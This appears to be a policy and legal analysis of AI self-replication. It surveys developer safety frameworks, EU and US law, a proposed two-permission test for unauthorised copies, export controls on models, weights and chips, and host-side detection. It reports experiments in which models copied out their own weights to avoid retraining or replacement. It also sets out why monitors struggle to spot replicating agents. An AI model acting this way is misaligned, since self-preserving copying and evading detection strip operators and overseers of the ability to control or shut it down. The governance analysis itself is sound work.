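A developer can set rules for its own agents, but a court or regulator would need a definition of replication that also works for agents on other companies' servers. No statute seems to contain one. Laws and company policies that mention replication treat it as an ability a model might have, or as one way people might lose control of it. An engineer could not use any of them to determine whether she may make a particular copy.

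### Replication in company policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a threshold at a model that showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A model that reached the threshold would have needed stricter protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on safeguards, but ASL-3 would not follow automatically. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had come to believe that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found the change unsettling because Anthropic had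 not explained its reasoning. This criticism is mostly fair, since the log gives no argument for its conclusion. Replication had also become less central. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces a passage that presents the checkpoint as a step towards automated AI research and other worrying abilities, and mentions autonomous replication only as an example in brackets.

Air and colleagues point out that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Replication is still absent from version 3.4, from July 2026, which has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research and one for misaligned AI in "high-stakes settings". This last threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. An agent that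 copied itself out of Anthropic's research cluster might well count, but one that copied itself between a customer's web servers probably wouldn't.

Even for that threshold, Anthropic promises only to publish details of its models' abilities and its monitoring. It recommends stronger measures to the whole industry, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic does not commit to them unilaterally. Anthropic has also found its remaining definitions hard to write. It revised the threshold for automated research twice in less than five months and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

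OpenAI made a similar change in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. It moved autonomous replication from its tracked categories, where a sufficiently capable model needs safeguards before release, to its research categories, which it only studies. OpenAI did this because its account of how the harm would come about was not yet mature enough. The category covers a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model must be able to do all this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories".

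Cybersecurity is a tracked category, so an agent that spreads by hacking counts as a cybersecurity risk rather than a replication risk. OpenAI already has strict requirements for such models. Its *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level. The replication category therefore covers only agents that spread without hacking, for example by renting servers, and still cause harm on the scale of a war, and few agents are likely to do both.

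The definition may not last. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. In late September it was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Google has no replication threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a level for models that can learn about their own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The framework comes closest to replication in a remark that security measures for the weights also protect against a model "exfiltrating itself". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the worry as models interfering with their operators' ability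 to direct, modify or shut them down.

These companies may have had a good reason to stop using replication as a threshold. A threshold is useful if it separates dangerous models from ordinary ones, and by 2026 a free model with 27 billion parameters replicated in some of Air and colleagues' runs. But a legal definition of the act would still be useful, just as a definition of burglary is useful even though almost anyone can break a window.

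### European and American law

The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists models that make copies of themselves among possible risks. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories must assess their most capable models for four named risks, including loss of control. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy that uses the Code's wording, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It then lists eight possible sources of the risk, including self-replication. A company can investigate self-replication as a source of risk without deciding which copies count as replication.

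California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of several ways, which include "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The comparison with a person lets a court apply this test even though software cannot commit a crime.

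An agent that secretly copies itself is evading control in the ordinary sense, but the law's other conditions exclude almost every such case. Few copies will contribute to 50 deaths. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need:

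10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is about 620 trillion tokens, roughly forty times the web collection that *RedSage* describes. The small models that could run on a stranger's computer therefore fall well outside the law's scope.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Loss of control counts as one if it causes death or injury. Deception can count without any injury if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So if a model secretly copied itself, its developer might have to report the incident because of the deception, but not because of the copying.

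OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Californian law and the European Code, and the framework combines their definitions of loss of control. Its list of possible causes mentions self-improvement twice but not self-replication. The closest thing to replication is an example in the highest of its three risk tiers, a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

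New York's legislature came closer to defining replication. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, would have required developers to report the "escape of the model weights" or a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the incident provided demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The second phrase would have fit an agent that copies itself on its own initiative, although developers would have had to decide how much initiative required a report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that largely replaced its definitions with California's. The Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

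### Six cases

A legal definition of replication would have to deal with cases like these:

1. An engineer's script installs an open-weight model on ten rented servers.
2. A cluster starts more copies of an agent when load rises.
3. A company backs up its own weights to a second site.
4. A tester working under contract has an agent copy itself around a closed network.
5. An agent breaks into a server and copies itself there.
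6. An agent lawfully rents a server and copies itself there without its operator's knowledge.

Most people would presumably want a rule to cover the break-in and the secretly rented server, but not the other four cases. The rented server is the least obvious case, because it damages no one's computer and the rental company gets paid. But the operator doesn't know that a second agent exists and so can't switch it off.

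Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that somebody planned to replace them. An agent that already has a company account for renting servers would need no hacking skill to do the same.

The simplest version of each type of definition might read as follows. None of them is an existing law.

- **Function-based:** putting a model on another computer, with the software it needs, and starting it there.
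- **List-based:** using a program on an official list of kits built to spread AI agents.
- **Outcome-based:** making a copy that could lead to serious harm or to loss of human control.
- **Purpose-based:** making, supplying or using a program designed mainly to put copies on computers illegally.
- **Authorisation-based:** putting a copy on a computer without permission from the computer's owner.

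| Case | Should the rule apply? | Function | List | Outcome | Purpose | Server owner's permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Script for ten servers | No | Applies | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| 2. Growing cluster | No | Applies | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| 3. Backup | No | No, as nothing starts | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| 4. Closed test | No | Applies | If the kit is on the list | Unclear | No | No |
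| 5. Break-in | Yes | Applies | If the kit is on the list | Unclear | If a person intended it | Applies |
| 6. Secretly rented server | Yes | Applies | If the kit is on the list | Unclear | No | No |

### Functions, lists and outcomes

The function-based definition covers both harmful cases, but also three of the four harmless ones. A drafter could improve it by requiring that an agent, not a person, work out the steps. This would exclude the engineer's script and a cluster that follows a fixed rule about load. It would still cover the tester and any engineer who asks an agent to set itself up on a new server.

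That would be a much better function-based definition than the one in the export controls on intrusion software. However, it would get worse over time, because companies are giving agents more of their server work and a growing share of ordinary deployments would meet it.

The word "itself" would also be a problem for the drafter. A rule that covers only an agent that copies itself misses the runs in which Claude installed Qwen's weights, but a rule that covers an agent that installs any model includes agents whose job is to install models for customers. A rule about weights would also miss an agent that copies only its harness.

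A list would be easier to apply, and could include kits like the one Guan and colleagues wrote for their worm, but not the everyday programs that Air and colleagues' agents used. The government could instead list models, perhaps every model that has passed a replication test. Qwen3.6-27B would be on that list, so the rule would apply to the engineer if her script installed it. The list would also not cover a new model until someone tested it.

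An outcome-based definition avoids these technical details but, like the 2026 biology policy, requires a forecast. A single copy on a forgotten server may do nothing for a year, or it may lead to a series of further copies. The chance of each further copy depends on which machines the existing copies can reach, and the person applying the rule usually won't know that.

What an outcome-based rule covers depends on its threshold for harm. Under California's threshold of 50 casualties, the break-in and the rented server would almost always fall outside the rule. If any financial loss were enough, the break-in would count because the owner has to pay somebody to clean the machine. The rented server might also count because of the bill, but so would a cluster that started one copy too many under heavy load. An outcome-based rule works best after the event, when a court can establish what the copy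 did.

### Programs made for crime

The Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, offers one criminal-law approach to dual-use tools. It requires its members to outlaw breaking into computers, intercepting data, and interfering with data or systems. Article 6 extends this to making, selling or otherwise supplying a program "designed or adapted primarily" for one of these offences, if the person acts intentionally and "without right". It also covers supplying a password with the intent that somebody use it for such an offence. A separate paragraph excludes programs made or supplied for other purposes, such as authorised testing.

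The treaty's explanatory report describes the word "primarily" as a compromise. Some negotiators considered covering only programs that exist exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could rarely have proved that a program had no other purpose. A rule covering every program that criminals can use would have included ordinary administration tools. The negotiators expected the compromise to exclude most dual-use programs.

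Germany's version, section 202c of its criminal code, came into force in 2007 without the word "primarily". It punishes people who make, obtain or distribute programs whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data, if they do so in preparation for such an offence. Security specialists objected that the purpose of a password-testing program depends on its user. The manager of a security company, a university teacher and a private computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

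In May 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because the section did not apply to what the three were doing. It explained that somebody must have developed or modified the program with the intention of using it for these offences, and that this intention must be visible from outside, for example in the program's design or in advertising aimed at criminals. Being suitable for crime is not enough. The court added that a tester who obtains real malware for authorised work lacks the intent to prepare an offence.

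Bratus objected that the export controls depended on a programmer's intention but provided no way to discover it. The German court also relied on intention, but it required outward evidence, which answers the objection fairly well. Without that evidence, a prosecutor has no case, so uncertainty about intention mostly benefits the programmer.

Air and colleagues published their prompts, setup scripts and practice targets for anyone to download. The material helps an agent break into a computer and install a copy of a model, so by function it resembles a worm. But the researchers made it to measure what models can do, and the targets are applications they built themselves. The German ruling would very probably protect them, but not someone who adapted the material to attack strangers' servers and advertised it for that purpose.

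So a purpose-based rule suits ready-made replication kits and would affect almost no engineers. It works much less well when an agent replicates with ordinary tools. If a person told the agent to break in, the only thing made for the crime may be the prompt, and it is unclear whether a prompt counts as a program. Prosecutors would probably charge that person with the break-in instead. If nobody told the agent to break in, nobody had a criminal purpose. The rule is even harder to apply when the agent rents a server, because the agent has committed none of the treaty's computer offences and its operator wanted it to do something else.

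### The server owner's permission

A rule based on the server owner's permission gives the right answer in five of the six cases, more than any other rule. Applying it doesn't require predicting harm or finding out why somebody wrote a program. The American export rule on intrusion software and OpenAI's conditions for its security customers already use a test of this kind. The 2014 exfiltration proposal was also based on permission.

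The rule does not cover the secretly rented server, because the machine's owner has given permission. The rental company agreed to rent it out and allows its customers to run language models. The rule still would not apply if the agent rented a hundred more. Yet the operator has lost control most completely in this case, because no victim is likely to notice the copy and complain.

A lawyer might reply that the rental company's permission is invalid, because its contract is with a person or a company and an agent that pretends to act for its operator has obtained the server by deception. A court might accept that argument if the agent had opened an account under a false name. But if the operator had given the agent a company account and told it to rent whatever servers its work required, the contract would be valid, even though the operator had not agreed to the copy.

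Another possible reply is that whoever rents a server should count as its owner for this purpose. This makes sense for a break-in, where the victim is often a company that rents its servers. It helps with the secret copy only when the agent uses its operator's account, because then the tenant and the operator are the same company. If the agent pays with money it earned elsewhere, there may be no human tenant to ask.

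A rule could instead require only the operator's permission. It would cover the secret copy but not copies made by an agent that a criminal sends to break into other people's servers, because the criminal is the operator and approves every copy.

### A test with two permissions

The repaired test is this reference's own construction and comes from no statute or company policy. **The rule covers a copy if either the owner of the machine or the responsible operator of the model has not authorised it.**

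Here, "owner" includes a tenant who rents the machine. The responsible operator is the person or company that set the agent to work, and a copy of a copy has the same responsible operator as the original. For weights that a developer keeps on its own servers, such as Claude's, the developer also has to authorise any copy.

| Owner of the machine | Responsible operator | Owner-only rule | Two-permission rule | Example |
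|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | No | No | Cases 1 to 4 |
| Refuses or doesn't know | Agrees | Applies | Applies | A criminal sends an agent to break in |
| Agrees | Refuses or doesn't know | No | Applies | Case 6 |
| Refuses or doesn't know | Refuses or doesn't know | Applies | Applies | Case 5, if the agent acts on its own |

Under this test, a copy is lawful only if the agent's operator and the owner of the computer receiving the copy have both agreed to it. The engineer has permission from her employer and the rental company. The tester runs the agent herself and has a contract with the client who owns the closed network. The rule needs no special exemption for the engineer, the tester or research. It covers an agent that installs another model's weights as well as one that installs its own, as long as the copy carries on the agent's work.

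The difficulty now is deciding what counts as "authorised". In Zhang and colleagues' cluster, the operator had clearly allowed some copying, and some agents clearly did more than the operator had asked for, but nobody had said how much was allowed.

The best remedy is probably for operators to state limits in advance, such as at most five copies, only in this cluster and only until Friday. This would take little extra work, because the standard Kubernetes feature for adding copies automatically already requires a maximum number. A sixth copy would then be unauthorised, and nobody would have to argue about whether the service needed it.

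The law would need a default for operators who state no limit. If silence meant refusal, thousands of companies would break the law whenever their systems made copies to handle more traffic. But an operator whose silence was treated as consent could never complain about a secret copy on a rented server. A reasonable compromise is to treat a general instruction as permission to make copies only on machines the operator already uses for that service. The surplus copies in the cluster would then be lawful, which is a real gap but a tolerable one, because the operator can see and delete them.

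An operator could also try to escape the rule with a contract that lets the agent copy itself wherever it finds this useful. The operator would then have authorised the secret copy, and the rule would not apply to it. The law could allow such contracts but make the operator responsible for whatever the copies do, which would give most companies a good reason to write narrower permissions.

Cases involving stolen credentials are easier in principle, because only a server's owner can give permission. If an agent finds a password in a database and uses it to install a copy, the owner hasn't authorised the copy even though the password worked, so the rule applies.

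The case is harder when the agent has a valid login for another job. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used his valid login to look up a number plate for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal computer-crime law, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. An agent with a valid login for tidying log files might have a similar defence if the law covered only access. The two-permission test concerns permission for the copy, so the owner's consent to the login would not be enough.

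Criminals can also steal the operator's credentials and tell its agent to make copies, and they will look like the responsible operator. The rule applies because the real operator hasn't authorised the copying, but the agent and the developer would have little chance of noticing.

A person who deliberately releases a self-copying agent has authorised all of its copies, so the rule depends on whether the owners of the machines gave permission. It applies from the first break-in. It should also apply if the person hides the agent inside a free game and counts a click on the terms of service as permission, as long as the law requires owners to know what they are agreeing to.

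But the person could rent every server honestly. The rental company and the operator would then both have agreed, so the rule would not apply, however many copies there were and however unwise the project was. Letting either party withdraw permission would help in some cases, because a copy that kept running after either told it to stop would be unauthorised. It would not help against someone who pays the bills on time and never wants the copies to stop. A government worried about this would need a separate rule, probably one based on outcomes, and would have to accept the uncertainty that comes with it.

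### Who could use the definition

The test identifies an unauthorised copy but doesn't establish who is at fault. In the rented-server case, the operator may have done nothing wrong, and punishing a company for something its agent hid from it would be harsh. Requiring the operator to report the copy and shut it down would be fairer, with penalties for operators who ignored earlier warnings. California already requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, regardless of criminal intent.

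A court could apply the test using familiar evidence, such as contracts, written instructions and cloud account records. A monitor has to decide much sooner, and needs some record of what the operator has authorised. Some companies already keep one. One security measure that Anthropic planned in 2024 was to require staff to define all new production infrastructure in code, with the security team reviewing any changes (Anthropic, 2026). A monitor could compare this code with the copies that are running and ask about any that the code doesn't include. It wouldn't find a copy on an outside server that way, but if it could read the agent's session, it might notice the agent renting a machine that isn't in the code.

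The test can't be used to filter training data, because it defines an act by whether it was permitted, and a manual explaining how to carry out the act doesn't show that. A filter would have to keep or remove the manual before anyone had asked for permission.

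## Controlling models, weights and computing instead of knowledge

Besides knowledge, a replicating agent needs a machine with enough graphics memory and a capable model, either as a copy of the weights or through continued access to the company that runs it. Governments and developers could control these things instead of systems administration knowledge. This is attractive because far fewer people handle them. A handful of companies hold the weights of the leading models, while almost every company with a server has somebody who can copy a file to it.

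In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two models because it was worried about hacking, not replication. The restriction is nevertheless the closest thing so far to a test of this kind of control.

### The order of 12 June 2026

An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the order expressly created no mandatory licensing. Anthropic gave the government an early look at Claude Fable 5, then released it on 9 June along with the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.

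Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. Accounts of what followed differ. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much less serious problem. It says the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

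At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, also lost access.

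Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It wrote that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute. Its later tests, in which weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, support its position. The government did not publish its evidence during the dispute, so outsiders had only Anthropic's tests to judge by.

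On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. It exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day OpenAI released its newest models to only a small group of customers at the request of the government, which apparently sent it no letter. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

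### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but none had been as broad as this one.

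The letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly, because the order applied equally to people from other countries, such as a Canadian programmer and a British safety tester.

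A more basic objection is that nothing seems to have been exported. A Fable 5 user sends text to a server and gets text back, while the weights stay on the server. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

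Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule that treats some disclosures to foreigners inside the United States as exports. The rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. It excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government might argue that a chat with Fable is a release because a foreign laboratory could collect enough of its answers to train an imitation, a method called distillation. But it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chat a release when the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make object code one.

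Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. He separated three things that an order might control. Weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also qualify, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. A ban on all foreign access is the hardest to justify, because it would make sense only as a precaution if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. On this view, the order's legality depends partly on how well a classifier works, which would be difficult for a judge to assess.

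Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, asking the court to set the order aside. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It dropped the case once access returned, as its law firm notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the order, so the department could issue another like it.

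### Two product names and no definition

The order used a list-based definition, naming only "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". It did not specify which capabilities would make a model need a licence.

That had advantages. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement needed four years to fix their definition of intrusion software, and the American version took even longer. The June order took effect within hours, and Lutnick withdrew it 18 days later with another letter. No programmer had to work out whether a debugger or a remote-login tool was covered. The order still caused a lot of collateral damage, but that was because Anthropic couldn't apply the nationality condition, not because of any doubt about which products the order covered.

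The order's main drawback was that it left out other models with the same ability. Weaker models matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, but the order covered none of these three. The gap would have been just as large for replication, since Claude Opus 4.6, which produced working copies in most of Air and colleagues' runs, remained available throughout.

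Other developers could not tell from the order whether they would get a letter about their next model, or what they would have to fix if they did. Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. A published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could still write one by identifying the technical features that worry it and adding them to a temporary category of its control list.

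Any such standard for replication would also have to drop the condition about nationality, because an American company's agent can copy itself to a server in Ohio without involving a foreigner.

### Controls on weights

Export control suits weights better than access, because exporting weights means sending a file somewhere. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of certain closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. The rule also required data centres with a special authorisation to meet basic security requirements from January 2026.

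On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning it. The classification for model weights stayed on the American control list, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Requiring a licence to export closed weights would have affected very few system administrators, since hardly any of them handle such files. It would also have done little to prevent replication, because an agent copying itself would not apply for a licence, and a copy made inside the country is not an export. The developer's security against theft could stop an agent from copying its own weights out, and it works the same way against a spy, an employee or the model itself.

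A 2024 experiment cited by Air and colleagues gives some reason to want that security. Researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests. The 2024 result is probably better evidence of what a model might do under unusual pressure than of what present models do in ordinary use.

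The size of the file makes it easier to protect. Suppose a developer lets a server that holds a 119-gigabyte model send out no more than 10 megabits a second. If a token of text takes about four bytes, that still leaves room for roughly 300,000 tokens of answers every second. But copying the weights would take:

119 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second ≈ 95,000 seconds, or about 26 hours

At a gigabit a second, the same copy would take 16 minutes. Compression would help the thief somewhat, but a day is a long time to copy data unnoticed, and the leading models are probably much larger than this one. The limit interferes little with normal work because such a server normally sends out only text. It would be unworkable on an ordinary company's servers, where people move backups, databases and models all the time.

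### Controls on computing

Somebody has to supply the machine a copy runs on, and if it is rented, the cloud company could check who the customer is. In January 2024 the Bureau proposed requiring such checks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes similar to those of banks. They would also have had to report when foreign customers trained large AI models that might be useful for cyberattacks, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains.

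The proposal defined cloud services broadly. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition included domain-name services and the networks that deliver web content, neither of which can run a language model. No final rule seems to have followed.

Identity checks would help only when an agent tries to open an account under a false name. An agent that uses its operator's account would pass, because the operator is a real customer, and one that breaks into somebody else's server would avoid the check because it never becomes a customer. The reporting duty would miss replication almost entirely, because it covered training models and a replicating agent only has to run one.

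In November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule on remote access to chips, and it is now in force. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to access advanced American chips that they could not import. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The rule also covers data centres that start serving such customers later. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

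*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) points out that the rule narrows the Bureau's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. The drafting is much more careful than in the June order. The licence applies to a physical chip, and "significant" has a number attached to it: 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An A100 graphics processor manages about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold equals:

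12,000,000 ÷ (312 × 16) ≈ 2,400 A100s

An engineer can apply that definition with a calculator, unlike "standard execution path". The threshold is sensible for companies that train large models, but two of the smaller Qwen models in Air and colleagues' experiment replicated onto a machine with a single A100. A rule aimed at replication would therefore need a threshold about 2,400 times lower. The rule would then apply to thousands of small companies and university laboratories.

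| Control | Status in December 2026 | Effect on an unwanted copy of a small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ended on 30 June 2026 | None |
| Licence for exporting closed weights | Never enforced, no longer in the regulations | None |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | A proposal from 2024 | Could stop an agent from renting a server under a false name |
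| Licence for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely | In force since 19 November 2026 | None at this scale |

### What a hosting provider could see

A hosting company could also look for copies on its machines, whoever the customer is. Air and colleagues list four signs of a replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual use of the graphics processors, new processes running the vLLM inference server, and network scans for other machines.

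Not everybody can see every sign of a running copy. A company that rents out a whole machine can usually measure its network traffic and how hard its graphics processors are working, but generally cannot see which programs are running unless the customer lets it install monitoring software. The customer can see the programs but may never check them. For a copy on a hacked server, the most useful clue might be a graphics processor that suddenly starts working at three in the morning after the owner has left the machine idle for a month.

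Air and colleagues also give four reasons why detection is difficult:

- **Different transfer methods.** Their agents had no fixed way of moving the weights.
- **Different configurations.** Each copy had its own folders, startup scripts and settings, so there is no fixed pattern to search for.
- **Overlap with legitimate work.** People who work with machine learning move large models and start inference servers routinely.
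- **Speed.** A replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant.

The overlap with legitimate work is the most serious of these problems, because it would remain even if a provider had perfect information. The choice of transfer method matters less, since a 119-gigabyte transfer is the same size whichever program sends it. A provider could monitor the volume of transfers instead, but it would then notice every other large transfer as well. Smaller models are also harder to spot. The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and engineers often compress them further.

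The comparison of speeds is a little misleading. Air and colleagues measured how long a copy took on a prepared target, excluding the search for suitable machines. If copies doubled every hour for ten days, there would be more of them than there are computers. If they doubled every two days, which is closer to what Zhou and Freeman expect, one copy would become 32 in that time. Removing those would be tedious but not hopeless. The ten-day figure also covers companies dealing with intrusions of every kind, and a provider looking for new inference servers might notice one much sooner.

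### The burden on engineers

The engineer who moves Qwen3.5 to a rented server would find most of these controls easier to live with than a model that screens her requests. She would prove her identity once, when she opened the account, and protecting closed weights would not affect her. Request screening can interrupt her at any point in the job, and she may have to contest the result if a classifier flags an ordinary command as an attack.

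Monitoring by the host could be light or heavy, depending on what the host does with an alarm. For example, the host could simply message a customer when a language model starts on her machine. She can ignore the message if she started the model, and otherwise it alerts her to a copy she didn't start. The overlap with legitimate work is then much less of a problem, because the alarm goes to the person who knows whether she wanted the copy, while a classifier in the model has to infer this from the conversation.

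Such messages would have weaknesses. A company that starts hundreds of inference servers a day would soon stop reading them, so it would need a way to register its normal activity in advance. An agent with access to her email could delete the message. Some providers might also prefer to shut down a suspicious machine before asking about it. That would be worse than refusing a request, because it could cut off all the users of a working service.

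A hosting provider that inspects programs and files to find replicating agents can also see a great deal of its customers' private information. Many customers would reasonably accept alerts based on traffic and processor use, but not software that reads their files. Monitoring only traffic and processor use misses more, and it cannot cover machines that companies keep in their own offices.

### What open weights do to these controls

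Most of these controls require a company that can cut off someone's access. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 for everyone in an evening because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic controlled or had contracts for. Alibaba cannot do the same with Qwen3.6-27B, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep, copy and run them without contacting Alibaba again.

Most of the methods in this section stop working once a model's weights are published. Access can no longer be licensed, and protecting the weights against theft is pointless when anyone can download them for free. The January 2025 rule did not attempt to control published weights, and Reddie's explanation is that nobody can contain their distribution after release. A customer check can still stop someone from renting a machine to run the model, but not from using one they already own.

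Models of this kind can already replicate against easy targets. Qwen3.6-27B did so in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse, using a single A100. Air and colleagues add that the two smaller Qwen3.6 models are under the size limit that the research group Epoch AI uses for models suited to consumer graphics cards. They did not run the experiment on such cards, where a model would probably be slower and might have less context. But if replication works there too, the possible hosts will include gaming computers, which no cloud company monitors.

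*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is too strong for closed models. The June order was badly designed, but it did cut off access to Fable 5, which was possible because Anthropic itself was the chokepoint. The argument is much better for open-weight models, where the only physical thing left to control is the computer.

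A government could still restrict future releases, for example by requiring tests before a developer publishes new weights. That might keep more capable replicators out of circulation, but other countries would have to cooperate, since some of the best open-weight models are Chinese. It would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

### What is still scarce

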